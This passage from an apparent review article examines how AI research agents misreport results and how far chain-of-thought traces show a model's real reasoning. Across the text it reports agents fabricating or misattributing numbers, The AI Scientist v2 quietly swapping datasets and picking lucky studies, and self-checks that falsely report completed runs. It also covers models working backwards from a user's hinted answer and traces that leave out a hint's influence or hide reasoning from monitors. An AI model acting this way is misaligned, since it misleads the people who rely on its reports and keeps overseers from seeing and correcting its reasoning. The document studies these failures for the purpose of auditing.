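FabScore flagged 0.4% of the claims in FARS papers but more than half of those in papers by MLR-Agent, an agent from the benchmark MLR-Bench. MLR-Bench itself had reported that about 80% of agents' results were fabricated or invalid, a figure that Yang and colleagues cite as an early warning. Like the 21.2%, this is not a pure fabrication rate, because "invalid" can cover many other problems. Chen and colleagues suggest that FARS did better because it used stronger models and divided the work among several agents.

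AI reviewers also assessed the conference papers. FabScore flagged 1,027 claims in 38 of the 54 papers, and the reviews had raised concerns about 142 of those claims, or 13.8%. Most of the problems the reviewers noticed were contradictions within a paper. Of the 49 reviews that addressed a flagged claim, only about two mentioned a mismatch between the text and the code. FabScore flagged at least one claim in 59.3% of the accepted papers, compared with 81.5% of the rejected ones.

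### How much the logs help

Luo and colleagues measured how much seeing the files helps an auditor. They first studied how two research agents, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, go wrong. The agents had to sort strings of coloured shapes according to a hidden rule. The researchers had invented the task, so the agents could not have memorised the answers from the internet.

In one experiment, researchers secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data. Without access to those labels, a classifier could score no more than about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would suggest that the agent had looked at them. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs and 97.48% in another. In those runs it had replaced the data with a smaller sample or a dataset of its own, rather than looking at the test labels, and its papers sometimes failed to mention this. The hidden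 limit on the score worked like a check for impossible values, but an auditor can create such a limit only by setting the task.

They also found that an agent can mislead by picking the study with the best test score, even if every number it reports is true. Each agent chose its best study from five candidates, which the researchers had ranked by their scores in training and validation, the two stages before the final test. The AI Scientist v2 never picked the bottom study when the test scores followed the same ranking, but it did so in 49% of 200 trials after the researchers reversed the test scores to give that study the best one. A paper about that study could match its code and results file exactly and still mislead. A checker would need a log of all the attempts to see that the agent had tried several studies and kept the one that happened to do well on the test.

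For the audit, Luo and colleagues assembled 200 projects for each of four faults, half with the fault and half without. They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classify each project as having the fault or not, first from the paper alone and then from the paper, logs and code.

| Fault | Correct from the paper alone | Correct with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
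| Test data leaking into training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misleading choice of metric | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Picking the best result afterwards | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

With only the paper, the auditor did about as well as chance. It did much better with the logs and code, but still wrongly flagged 30.0% of the projects without the fault. If faults were rare, false alarms would far outnumber the real cases.

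The gains were largest for leaked test data and misleading metrics. The researchers planted these faults by hand because, they said, the faults were too rare in the agents' own work. To create a leak, they changed the code to include the test set in training, then edited the logs to match. A real agent might not leave such clear evidence, so the improvement of 15 to 17 percentage points for the other two faults is probably a better guide to what an auditor would gain in practice. But Gemini 2.5 Flash was a fairly light model even in 2025, and a current model might do better with the same files.

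### Papers about unsolved problems

By August 2026, agents could take on much harder research. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists, nearly all connected with US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. Nine of the strongest agents available each attempted all 15 projects, with no time limit, and submitted a paper with its code and logs.

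OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra then judged the 135 submissions against a list of requirements for each project. The integrity requirements included that reported numbers trace back to recorded outputs and that the code do what the paper described. The model graded every submission four times, and a requirement counted as met only if at least three of the four gradings found that it was.

Only 21 submissions passed the integrity check, and none met all the scientists' requirements. The check was very strict because a single failed item was enough to fail a paper. In typical failures, one paper claimed 400 rounds of training when its logs recorded 320, and another claimed ten repetitions when the agent had run nine. If passing 90% of the items had been enough, 31 papers would have passed.

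Among the 114 failures, 90 papers did not match their code, 85 contained numbers that contradicted the evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not completed. Only two presented hard-coded results as computed ones. These agents ran real experiments but described them wrongly, which is a different problem from the invented sensor readings.

An AI agent can falsely claim that its experiments are complete without any sign that it meant to cheat. In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four methods at two settings, but the script that launched its experiments left out one of the settings. The agent then wrote a program to check that everything had finished, and gave it the script's list of experiments instead of the original plan. The program reported that all 41 runs were complete, although four planned runs had never started. Its report was not independent evidence of completeness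 because it relied on the same faulty list. Lee and colleagues read the agents' working records for 64 submissions by hand and found overly lenient self-checking of some kind in 58.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh and colleagues went back to these submissions to find out where the unsupported numbers came from. They hand-labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers. After setting aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors, they judged 158 traceable to the right result and 53 unsupported. Forty-seven of the unsupported numbers appeared somewhere in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. The sample deliberately included extra numbers that were easy for their software to trace. Correcting for that lowers the share of unsupported numbers that existed elsewhere in the files to 81%.

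Some agents, for example, had reported a standard deviation as a mean, or the result of one run as the average of three. Searching the files for the reported value does not catch such cases. In the samples tested, such a search accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers.

Their alternative is a checker that also asks whether the words around a number fit the place where it appears in the files. It uses only result files that software wrote, such as logs and tables of output, and ignores the agent's notes and code. For each number in the paper, it finds every entry that rounds to the same value. It then compares the set of words near the number in the paper, $C$, with the set of words that label the entry, $E$:

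$$s = \frac{|C \cap E|}{\sqrt{|C \cup E|}\,\sqrt{|C|}}$$

Suppose the spam-filter report's words are "spam", "filter", "test" and "accuracy". An entry labelled "test accuracy" shares two of these four words, so it scores 2/(2 × 2) = 0.5, above the threshold of 0.12. An entry labelled "development accuracy" shares only one word and scores about 0.22, which also passes. The borrowed number could therefore pass if the sentence around it were this short. A longer sentence would usually lower the score.

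The checker then tests whether a match could be a coincidence. It makes ten decoys by moving the number up or down by a few units in its last decimal place, so 84.7 becomes 84.5, 84.9 and so on. It certifies the number only if the real value scores higher than every decoy. In one paper, an entropy of 0.8749 matched an entry labelled as that quantity, and no decoy scored as high. In another, a result of 0.1000 appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting, and the checker did not certify it.

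The decoys also cast doubt on the 81%. In a separate test, Alfaqeeh and colleagues shifted the last decimal place of 1,351 numbers by seven units, and 88% of the altered values still matched something in the files. A number that an agent had invented would therefore usually match something too. At least one of the 47 cases looks like this kind of accident, since the only match for a reported multiplier of 1.57 was a step's running time of 1.57 seconds. But Alfaqeeh and colleagues mention only a few such matches, and chance is an unlikely explanation when a baseline's score appears next to the new method's name. Misattribution is clearly common in these papers, but 81% is probably too high an estimate of its share.

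The six numbers that appeared nowhere don't prove fabrication either. An agent may have calculated a value while writing and never saved it, or taken it from earlier literature.

### Most uncertified numbers were genuine

Of the 85 labelled numbers that the checker certified, 78 were traceable, a precision of 92%. In papers that the researchers set aside until they had fixed the rules, 27 of 29 certified numbers were traceable. Members of the research team labelled the numbers without seeing the checker's verdicts, which makes this test stricter than FabScore's, though smaller.

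The checker achieves its precision by leaving most numbers undecided, and it certified only about 23% of those in the held-out papers. Of the 31 labelled numbers in those papers that it did not certify, 19 were traceable, so treating "not certified" as "false" would have been wrong for most of them. Some of the 19 were in sentences with many other results, which diluted the match, and others came from tables where neighbouring values had nearly identical labels.

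Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the human labellers, made different mistakes from the checker. It recognised about 95% of the traceable numbers but also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted 7. Of the 52 numbers that both accepted, 51 were traceable. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest certifying numbers with the checker first, then using a language model to sort the rest for people to review. They also suggest that agents copy values into papers directly from the result files instead of retyping them, which would prevent many of the errors.

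### When the judge comes from the same company

In *Into the Unknown*, GPT-6-Astra was both the judge and one of the nine agents. It passed 11 of its own 15 papers on integrity, the most of any agent. GPT-5.6-Sol, also from OpenAI, came second with six, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came third with four. Earlier research has found that language models can recognise their own writing and tend to prefer it, so the ranking needs an independent check.

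Lee and colleagues compared the judge with the scientists who had proposed the projects. The two agreed on all 41 points about whether a paper had achieved its goal. But the scientists weren't asked about integrity, so that agreement doesn't support the judge's verdicts on integrity.

To see whether the choice of judge mattered, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions with the same instructions. It passed 12 on integrity, compared with 6 for GPT-6-Astra. The table gives the average share of integrity items that each judge marked as failed.

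| Origin of the agent | Papers | GPT-6-Astra as judge | Claude Opus 5.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 13 | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Open-weight models | 9 | 27.6% | 23.9% |

Under the Anthropic judge, Claude Opus 5.5, the failure rate of Anthropic's agents dropped by 8.6 percentage points, more than that of any other group. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, so they don't establish favouritism. OpenAI's agents had few failures to begin with, and their failure rate fell by a larger proportion than that of Anthropic's agents. The judges also ran through different software, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the company.

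Both judges rated OpenAI's agents cleanest, so GPT-6-Astra's lead is unlikely to come only from grading its own papers. The word-matching checker also ranked them highest, and it contains no language model that could favour its own company's agents. It certified an average of 76% of the numbers in GPT-6-Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6-Sol's, against 8% to 17% for the other seven agents. However, it could process only four of GPT-6-Astra's papers because many folders were too large.

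As an agent, Claude Opus 5.5 doesn't fit this pattern well. The judge, GPT-6-Astra, rated its papers almost as highly as GPT-5.6-Sol's, but the checker certified only 14% of the numbers in Claude's papers. Only two or three of the judge's items for each paper were about tracing numbers, so it may have checked the main results and missed the rest. Alfaqeeh and colleagues read 14 of the uncertified numbers and found that some were traceable and others appeared in no file, but 14 is too few to settle the disagreement.

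Running the same judge repeatedly doesn't show whether its verdicts are correct, because a judge can be consistently wrong. In four runs on each of 52 submissions, GPT-6-Astra reached the same integrity verdict every time for 86.5% of the papers, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 69.2%. The two judges disagreed on 438 individual items in the regraded papers, and nobody has yet checked those items by hand to see which judge was right.

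## Derivations written backwards from the answer

An auditor can trace every number in a paper to the right file and still not know how the author arrived at the argument around them. In the fitted explanation, the agent took its cutoff of 0.6 from a colleague's note, then wrote a paragraph that derived 0.6 from the harm done by false alarms. That paragraph is a backward derivation, in which someone chooses steps because they reach a known result, then presents them as if they had led to it.

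### Justification and history

Working backwards isn't dishonest in itself. For example, the average of two positive numbers, $(a+b)/2$, is never smaller than $\sqrt{ab}$. A textbook proof starts from the fact that $(\sqrt{a}-\sqrt{b})^2$ can't be negative, expands the square to get $a + b - 2\sqrt{ab} \ge 0$, and rearranges. Few people would think of starting there unless they had worked back from the conclusion. The proof isn't misleading, because its only purpose is to show that the conclusion follows.

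The test is whether the reasoning is presented as an account of how the conclusion was reached or only as a justification for it. "We chose 0.6 because false alarms are costly" describes how the cutoff was chosen, and the agent's version of that claim was false. "A cutoff of 0.6 makes sense because false alarms are costly" only justifies the cutoff, and the justification may be a good one.

The line is harder to draw when a derivation ends in a comparison with a measurement. If a physicist calculates a speed that matches the measured one, the match supports the theory only if the calculation could have given a different speed. Someone who adjusts the steps until they produce the measured speed will get a match whether or not the theory is right. Presenting the match as a success therefore implies that the steps weren't adjusted this way, even if the text never says so.

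### Ptolemy's equinox

In the second century, Claudius Ptolemy wrote the *Almagest*, which was the standard work on astronomy for more than a thousand years. In his 1977 book *The Crime of Claudius Ptolemy*, the physicist Robert Newton argued that Ptolemy had calculated many of his reported observations from the theories they were supposed to support.

Anyone can check the argument for the autumn equinox of AD 139. Ptolemy says he observed it about an hour after sunrise, so at about 7 a.m. An earlier astronomer, Hipparchus, had put the equinox of 147 BC at midnight, and had estimated the length of the year as 365 + 1/4 − 1/300 days. Over the 285 years between the two dates, the part of the year beyond 365 whole days adds up to

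$$285 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{4} - \tfrac{1}{300}\right) = 70.3 \text{ days},$$

or 70 days and 7.2 hours. Counting from midnight, the formula gives 7:12 a.m., almost exactly what Ptolemy reported. But the year is really about 365.2422 days long, which gives only 69.0 days. If Hipparchus's time was roughly right, the equinox came about 30 hours before Ptolemy says he saw it.

The sign of working backwards here is that the result agrees with the formula more closely than the instruments allowed. Astronomers of the time could fix an equinox to within perhaps a quarter of a day, yet Ptolemy's reported time matches the formula to within minutes and contains the formula's error. Robert Newton found the same pattern in Ptolemy's other equinoxes and his summer solstice.

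Owen Gingerich, a historian of astronomy at Harvard, defended Ptolemy. He suggested that Ptolemy had made many real observations and published those that agreed best with his theory, at a time when nobody expected an astronomer to publish all the data. This could explain the close agreement, but it explains the 30-hour error less well. A badly aligned instrument could cause an error that large, but the result would match Hipparchus's arithmetic only by coincidence.

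### Isaac Newton's speed of sound

In his 1973 article "Newton and the Fudge Factor", the historian Richard Westfall described a different kind of adjustment in Isaac Newton's *Principia*. When Newton was preparing the second edition of 1713, his theory gave a speed of sound of 979 feet per second, but the best measurement was 1,142.

Newton closed the gap with two corrections. He supposed that sound crosses the solid particles of air instantly, which added a ninth to the speed. He also supposed that one part in eleven of the atmosphere was water vapour that took no part in the vibration, which multiplied the speed by about 21/20. Together, these give

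$$979 \times \tfrac{10}{9} \times \tfrac{21}{20} = 1142.$$

Newton had measured neither the particles nor the vapour. A century later, Pierre-Simon Laplace found that the gap actually arises because air heats up when a sound wave compresses it. Newton evidently chose his corrections to fit the answer, since the two unmeasured quantities have exactly the values needed to close the gap, to four figures. Westfall reported similar adjustments in Newton's work on the Moon and on the slow wobble of the Earth's axis, and traced some of them through letters between Newton and his editor, Roger Cotes.

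Newton printed the uncorrected speed, the measured speed and both assumptions, so a careful reader could see how he got from one number to the other. He invented no data, and his basic account of sound as a pressure wave was right. But he was wrong to offer the corrected speed's agreement with the measured one as support for the theory.

### Raw data made from a graph

In October 2020 Ranga Dias of the University of Rochester and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that a compound of carbon, sulphur and hydrogen conducts electricity without resistance at about 15°C and very high pressure. Part of the evidence was a magnetic signal, which they said they obtained by subtracting a background from the raw voltages.

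Dias and a co-author later released the raw voltages, and the physicists Jorge Hirsch and Dirk van der Marel compared them with the published signal. They found that one published curve was a smooth line plus a staircase of equal steps. Subtracting one noisy measurement from another should not leave such a regular structure. They argued that the data made more sense if someone had produced the "raw" voltages by adding a background to the published curve.

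Dias's team replied that they had defined the background themselves instead of measuring it separately, and that their measurements of electrical resistance supported the claim anyway. *Nature* retracted the paper in 2022 because it had not described this procedure, though the team objected to the retraction. In 2024 an investigation for the university concluded that Dias had committed misconduct, which he denies.

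In each of these cases, the supposed source contains something that could only have come from the result. Ptolemy's observation contains the same error as his theory, Newton's corrections are exactly the size of the gap he needed to close, and the critics say that Dias's voltages were constructed from the published curve. An auditor can look for the same thing in a language model's trace, such as a step that makes sense only if the model already had the answer.

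### A cosine that came from its answer

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a step that Claude 3.5 Haiku had worked out backwards from the answer. They asked it to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and told it that the user had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model has no way to calculate that cosine directly. It gave the cosine as 0.8, then multiplied by 5 to get 4.

The researchers traced the source of the 0.8 by breaking the model's internal activity into features, which are patterns they could label with a meaning such as "divide by 5", and mapping how these influenced one another. The map showed the model dividing the suggested 4 by 5. The model moved away from 0.8 when they suppressed the features involved, and when they changed the suggested answer, it wrote steps that ended at the new one. But when it had to find the square root of 0.64, which it can do, it reached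 the right answer whatever the user suggested.

The real cosine (with the angle in radians) is about 0.755, so anyone with a calculator could have spotted the false step. A backward derivation made only of true steps would contain no such error to find. The researchers picked these problems with a good idea of what they would find, and their map misses some of the computation. Their results show that models sometimes work backwards from a hint, but not how often.

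### Asking the question both ways

Anyone who can send a model questions can run a simpler test, without access to its internal activity. If a model reasons from facts to an answer, it should give opposite answers to "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?" Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, put 4,834 such pairs to 15 models from six developers and collected ten responses to each question.

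One pair of questions was about the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash noted that they were in different hemispheres and correctly answered no, as it did in 198 of 200 responses. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it still answered no in 126 of 200 responses, although the correct answer was yes. The published example of this error doesn't mention hemispheres and argues instead that places on different continents aren't south of each other in any practical sense. A reader who saw only one of these traces might find it convincing.

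The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model answered one version correctly at least 50 percentage points more often than the other. The model also had to lean towards yes or no by at least 5% across similar questions, and its errors had to go the same way as that lean. By this standard, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.49% of the pairs, Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7.42%, and DeepSeek R1 on 0.37%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget was unfaithful on two pairs, or 0.04%.

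A change of wording can affect which facts a model recalls, which may explain part of this. In the typical model, about half the unfaithful pairs involved only altered facts, such as two release dates for the same film. But in 18%, the model used the same facts and changed only the argument, which differences in recall can't explain. The researchers estimate that about 2% of the pairs remained ambiguous after filtering, so the lowest rates may not mean much.

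A longer trace isn't necessarily more honest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse with a budget of 64,000 tokens than with 1,024. It often declined to answer for lack of information when it had the smaller budget, but tended to invent reasons for a yes or a no when it had the larger one.

Passing the test doesn't prove that the written steps led to the answer. A model that recalls both answers correctly and then makes up an argument for each will pass every time. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore describe consistency as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

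They also searched solutions to problems from the Putnam, a very hard university math competition, for correct answers that the derivations don't support. One problem asks for which positive whole numbers $n$ the equation $2a^n + 3b^n = 4c^n$ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried a single set of values for $n = 2$, which failed. It then wrote that, after "careful examination of the constraints", it had found no solutions for any $n \ge 2$. The final answer, $n = 1$, is right, but the trace contains no such examination. When the researchers showed the step to the same model in a new chat, it classified the step as invalid. The model may have guessed the answer or partly memorized it. Memorization can't be the whole explanation, because similar shortcuts appeared on a 2024 exam that came out after the models' training data ended.

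### Signs of the answer before the trace

Researchers can investigate a single answer by looking at the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing each token. They can train a small program, called a probe, to predict something from those numbers, such as which option the model will choose.

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, trained probes to recognise when a model's answer depended on a hint. They tested three small open models (Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B) on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, algebra, science and common sense. Each model answered every question without a hint, then again with hints towards each option. A hint could be an expert's opinion, an answer already filled in as the model's own, or a tag hidden in the formatting.

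If a model switched to the hinted option, the researchers labelled its reasoning "motivated". If it chose that option with or without the hint, they labelled its reasoning "aligned". A reader can't easily tell the two apart, because both kinds of trace argue for the hinted answer. To make the test harder, the researchers left out traces that openly mentioned the expert or the tag.

Before the model had written any of its trace, the probes scored 65% to 82% at predicting which cases would become motivated, where guessing would score 50%. These early probes distinguished motivated from aligned answers about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small language model that read the whole trace. Probes applied at the end of the trace did clearly better than GPT-5-nano for Qwen and Gemma, but only slightly better for Llama.

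They also tracked the hint through the trace. When an expert's opinion pointed Qwen to an answer on a general-knowledge question, a probe could identify the hinted option 99% of the time at the start of the trace, close to the 25% expected by chance in the middle, and 95% near the end. The hint seems to fade while the model writes its argument and return as it gets to its answer.

GPT-5-nano is a weak reader, so a stronger model might find more in the text. The probes were also trained on labelled examples of the same kinds of question and hint, which an auditor investigating an unknown influence wouldn't have. And a probe can succeed by detecting something that merely accompanies motivated reasoning. Mirtaheri and Belkin don't know which features their probes rely on, or whether those features cause the behaviour.

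Changing the activations is a better way to test causes. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained a probe that could sometimes predict, before the trace began, whether a model would call an outside tool. They then pushed the activations towards the opposite decision, which reversed the model's behaviour in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark. The trace often gave reasons for the new decision rather than against it. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, similarly conclude that models trained to follow instructions often settle on an answer before they write any steps.

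### Easy questions and hard ones

Models also settle on answers early when nobody has given them a hint or altered their activations. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. At many points in each trace, they estimated the model's final answer in three ways:

- A probe read the activations up to that point.
- The model itself had to answer immediately, without finishing its trace.
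- Gemini 2.5 Flash read the text so far and said which answer it indicated, if any.

On MMLU, a broad exam that mostly tests recall, the probe and the forced answer were accurate almost from the start, long before Gemini could find an answer in the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the three estimates started near chance and improved more gradually.

The table compares how fast the probe and Gemini improved over a trace. A value near zero means they improved at about the same rate, as one would expect if the model were working out the answer in the trace.

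| Model | MMLU | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

DeepSeek-R1 seems to have needed its written steps for the hard questions but not for most of the easy ones. This difference is much smaller for GPT-OSS, so a trace on a hard question doesn't necessarily track the model's progress.

In one MMLU example, DeepSeek-R1 had to say what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe predicted the model's answer with over 90% confidence before the trace began. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning.

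An early answer doesn't prove that the later steps had no effect, though, because the model may be checking it. In another example, about the output of a line of Python code, the probe had reached 90% confidence in one option when the model wrote, at step 38, that the question was about Python 3, not Python 2. The text and the probe's reading then both changed to a different answer. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU as soon as the probe was 95% confident saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy, so some of the omitted text, though not most of it, affected the score.

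The model backtracked or reconsidered about half as often in traces where the probe stayed confident throughout (0.020 times per step, against 0.045 in the others). An auditor might treat these moments a little like crossings-out in a notebook, as modest evidence that the model was doing some work. But the researchers found no consistent link between the step where a model wrote that it was reconsidering and the step where its internal answer changed.

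*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) points out that reasoning can be post-hoc, written after the model has settled on an answer, and still be faithful to how the model reached it. If a model settles on an answer because it recalls a definition, and then writes the definition down, the explanation is true even though it was written afterward.

Li and colleagues inserted flawed steps into traces in which Qwen 3-4B assessed whether requests for music playlists were harmful, and tracked the model's activations. The internal signal for safety shifted only briefly in easy cases but for several steps in hard ones. This result partly follows from their definition of a hard case, which was one where errors in the trace made the model do worse.

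Some early readings may not mean that the model has solved the problem. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that in one case, while Qwen2.5-14B was working on a maths problem, the measured probability of its answer jumped from 0 to 1 between two steps of the derivation. The method may be detecting when the model is ready to write a particular answer rather than when it has solved the problem.

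### Traces written to order

Researchers usually have to infer that an answer came before its trace, but sometimes they can set up cases where it does. Developers often have questions and good answers but no reasoning connecting them, so they give a model both, have it write the missing steps, and train another model on those steps. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated traces this way in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, using Qwen3-4B-Thinking and 10,000 questions from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots.

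They measured how many of the answer's distinctive words appeared in each trace, and how much easier the trace made it to predict the answer. A third measure follows the writing itself. It uses entropy, written $H$, which is a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token. For each token of the trace $R$, they compare the entropy when the model sees only the question $Q$ with the entropy when it also sees the answer $A$, and take the average difference:

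$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{traj}} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t=1}^{|R|}\Big[H\big(p(\cdot \mid Q, R_{<t})\big) - H\big(p(\cdot \mid Q, A, R_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Suppose that without the answer, the model gives two possible next words equal probability, which is an entropy of 1 bit. If one of the words becomes 90% likely given the answer, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits, so this token contributes 0.53 bits. A high average means the answer was guiding the choice of words throughout.

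Telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end reduced the number of telltale words but increased the hidden dependence on the answer. Peng and colleagues compare this to how people trying not to think about something have to keep it in mind to avoid it. An auditor who searched the traces only for leaked words would have concluded that the instruction had worked. Having the model first write an outline of abstract steps without values, such as "calculate the ratio", lowered all three measures.

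To use the entropy measure as a forensic test, an auditor needs the model's token probabilities and the answer the model might have started from. Even a trace written without the answer may score above zero, because a correct answer helps to predict correct steps. The score is therefore useful mainly when compared with the scores of traces that the same model wrote without seeing the answer, which Peng and colleagues used as the low end of their scale.

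### How far to trust the new tools

A probe can detect only what its makers trained it to detect. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a more open-ended tool from Anthropic that turns activations into readable text. One language model describes the activations, and another tries to reconstruct them from the description alone. The two train together to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool helped find cases where the model apparently recognised that it was being tested but didn't say so.

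The descriptions are a language model's text about how a language model works, so they raise the same doubts as a reasoning trace. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not explicitly reward faithful explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore backed up their audit findings with independent methods. An outside auditor of a closed model needs the developer's help to use probes or tools like this one, because only the developer has the activations.

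Tools that read activations matter more now because the newest models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's traces less useful for monitoring than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team at Anthropic now focuses on research that is likely to help with safety within 18 months, rather than on explaining neural networks completely. Lindsey writes that the decline in readable reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and use these tools.

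## Testing whether the answer depends on the written steps

An auditor who can't read a model's activations may still be able to edit its reasoning trace, restart the model from the edited version and see whether the answer changes, which no investigator can do with a scientist's notebook.

### Five edits to one sum

Suppose a question asks how many pens a shop has left if it starts with 3 boxes of 12 and sells 8. The model writes two steps and answers 28:

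1. 3 × 12 = 36 pens.
2. 36 − 8 = 28 pens.

An auditor can test this trace in five ways.

- *Cut it short.* Keep step 1 and make the model answer immediately.
- *Corrupt a step.* Change step 1 to "3 × 12 = 46", delete what follows, and let the model continue.
- *Remove a step.* Delete step 1, keep step 2, and ask for the answer.
- *Insert a foreign step.* After step 1, add "Five of the pens are broken and don't count", and let the model continue.
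- *Add a hint.* Put "A teacher thinks the answer is 30" in the question, let the model write a new trace, and check whether it mentions the teacher.

| Edit | If the answer changes | If the answer is still 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut short | The model needed step 2 | The model could subtract without writing it down, or already had the answer |
| Corrupt | An answer of 38 means the model used the false 46 | The model ignored step 1, or repaired it |
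| Remove | Step 1 held something the rest lacked | Step 1 was idle, or step 2 repeated its result |
| Insert | An answer of 23 means the model acted on a step it didn't write | The model ignored or rejected the new step |
| Hint | An answer of 30 and no mention of the teacher mean the trace left out a cause | The hint had no visible effect, so there was nothing to mention |

An unchanged answer is hard to interpret because the model may not have used the step, may have found the same information in another step, or may have corrected the error. Here, deleting step 1 probably wouldn't change the answer, because the 36 also appears in step 2. The auditor could delete both copies to check whether the repetition matters, or look in the continuation for a correction such as "wait, 3 × 12 is 36".

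A changed answer is more informative if it is the one the edit implies. An answer of 38 follows from the false 46, whereas 31 might only mean that the edit confused the model. Even 38 shows only that the model used the edited trace, not that the original trace described how the model got 36. Jia and Mu (2026) likewise limit their claims in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* to the trace's effect on the answer.

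### The experiments of 2023

Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples that biased them towards a particular answer. The models gave that answer, and their traces justified it on other grounds without mentioning the examples.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, by Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic, introduced several of the tests that edit the trace. In one question, 30% of "Huhulians" own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two and chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% in its trace to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67% instead.

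The trace's influence on the answer varied greatly across the eight multiple-choice tests. The written steps changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Replacing the trace with rows of dots didn't improve accuracy, so the benefit of a trace wasn't just extra computing time. Rewording the trace did little harm, which is evidence against a code hidden in the phrasing.

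Larger models seemed to depend less on their traces. On seven of the eight tests, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing a trace more often than a 175-billion-parameter model did. The researchers could not independently check how either model reached its answers, so they could rule out some kinds of unfaithfulness but not confirm that a trace was faithful.

### Hints that go unmentioned

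*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 Anthropic study, gave reasoning models hints. According to Jia and Mu's summary, models that relied on a hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time.

Whether a model acknowledges a hint may depend heavily on whether the hint is helpful or harmful. In *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Cornish and Rogers (2025) tested the model on 445 logic puzzles. It acknowledged strong harmful hints in 94.6% of cases but helpful ones in less than 2%. The helpful hints still affected the model, which rechecked its answers significantly less often when given one. Someone reading these traces would conclude that the model responds mainly to harmful hints.

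Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to calling every such omission unfaithful. Any trace short enough to read has to leave out most of the computation, so it may be incomplete without being false. They first reproduced the usual result with three small models, whose traces didn't mention the hint in at least 80% of the cases where it changed the answer. They then sampled 128 traces per question and estimated the chance that at least one of several traces would mention the hint. For Gemma-3-4B and a hint attributed to a Stanford professor, that chance reached about 90% with 16 traces.

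This helps an auditor less than it may seem to. If each trace mentions the hint with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ traces does is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k,$$

which comes to 89% for $k = 16$ even if $p$ is only 13%. An auditor usually has just one trace, the one behind the answer in dispute. And when the hint was in the question's metadata or marked with black squares, sampling more traces made little difference.

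Their other finding, that a hint can affect the answer through the trace without appearing in it, is more important for forensics. In the pens example, a model that had seen the teacher's 30 might write that the shop got two free pens with its boxes, then correctly calculate 38 − 8 = 30. The answer would depend on that step, and deleting it would probably change the answer, but the teacher would still not appear in the trace.

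### Corrupting steps in newer models

Saffarini's *Decorative Chain-of-Thought* audited eleven models from Anthropic and OpenAI, ranging from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.7. The audit used 30 problems and damaged the reasoning for each in four ways: a wrong calculation, a reversed inference, a false fact and a missing step. In each of the 1,320 trials, the model had to give one answer that followed the damaged reasoning and another worked out from scratch.

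In about a fifth of trials, the model's answer on its own trace didn't change after the damage, even though the model could repeat the damaged reasoning on request. This rules out an inability to follow the altered text. By the audit's overall measure, 56.1% of trials were faithful, with 67–69% for the newest large models and 35–42% for the smallest. The trend in the 2023 experiments was the opposite. The difference may be partly because newer models are better at following an instruction to give two separate answers.

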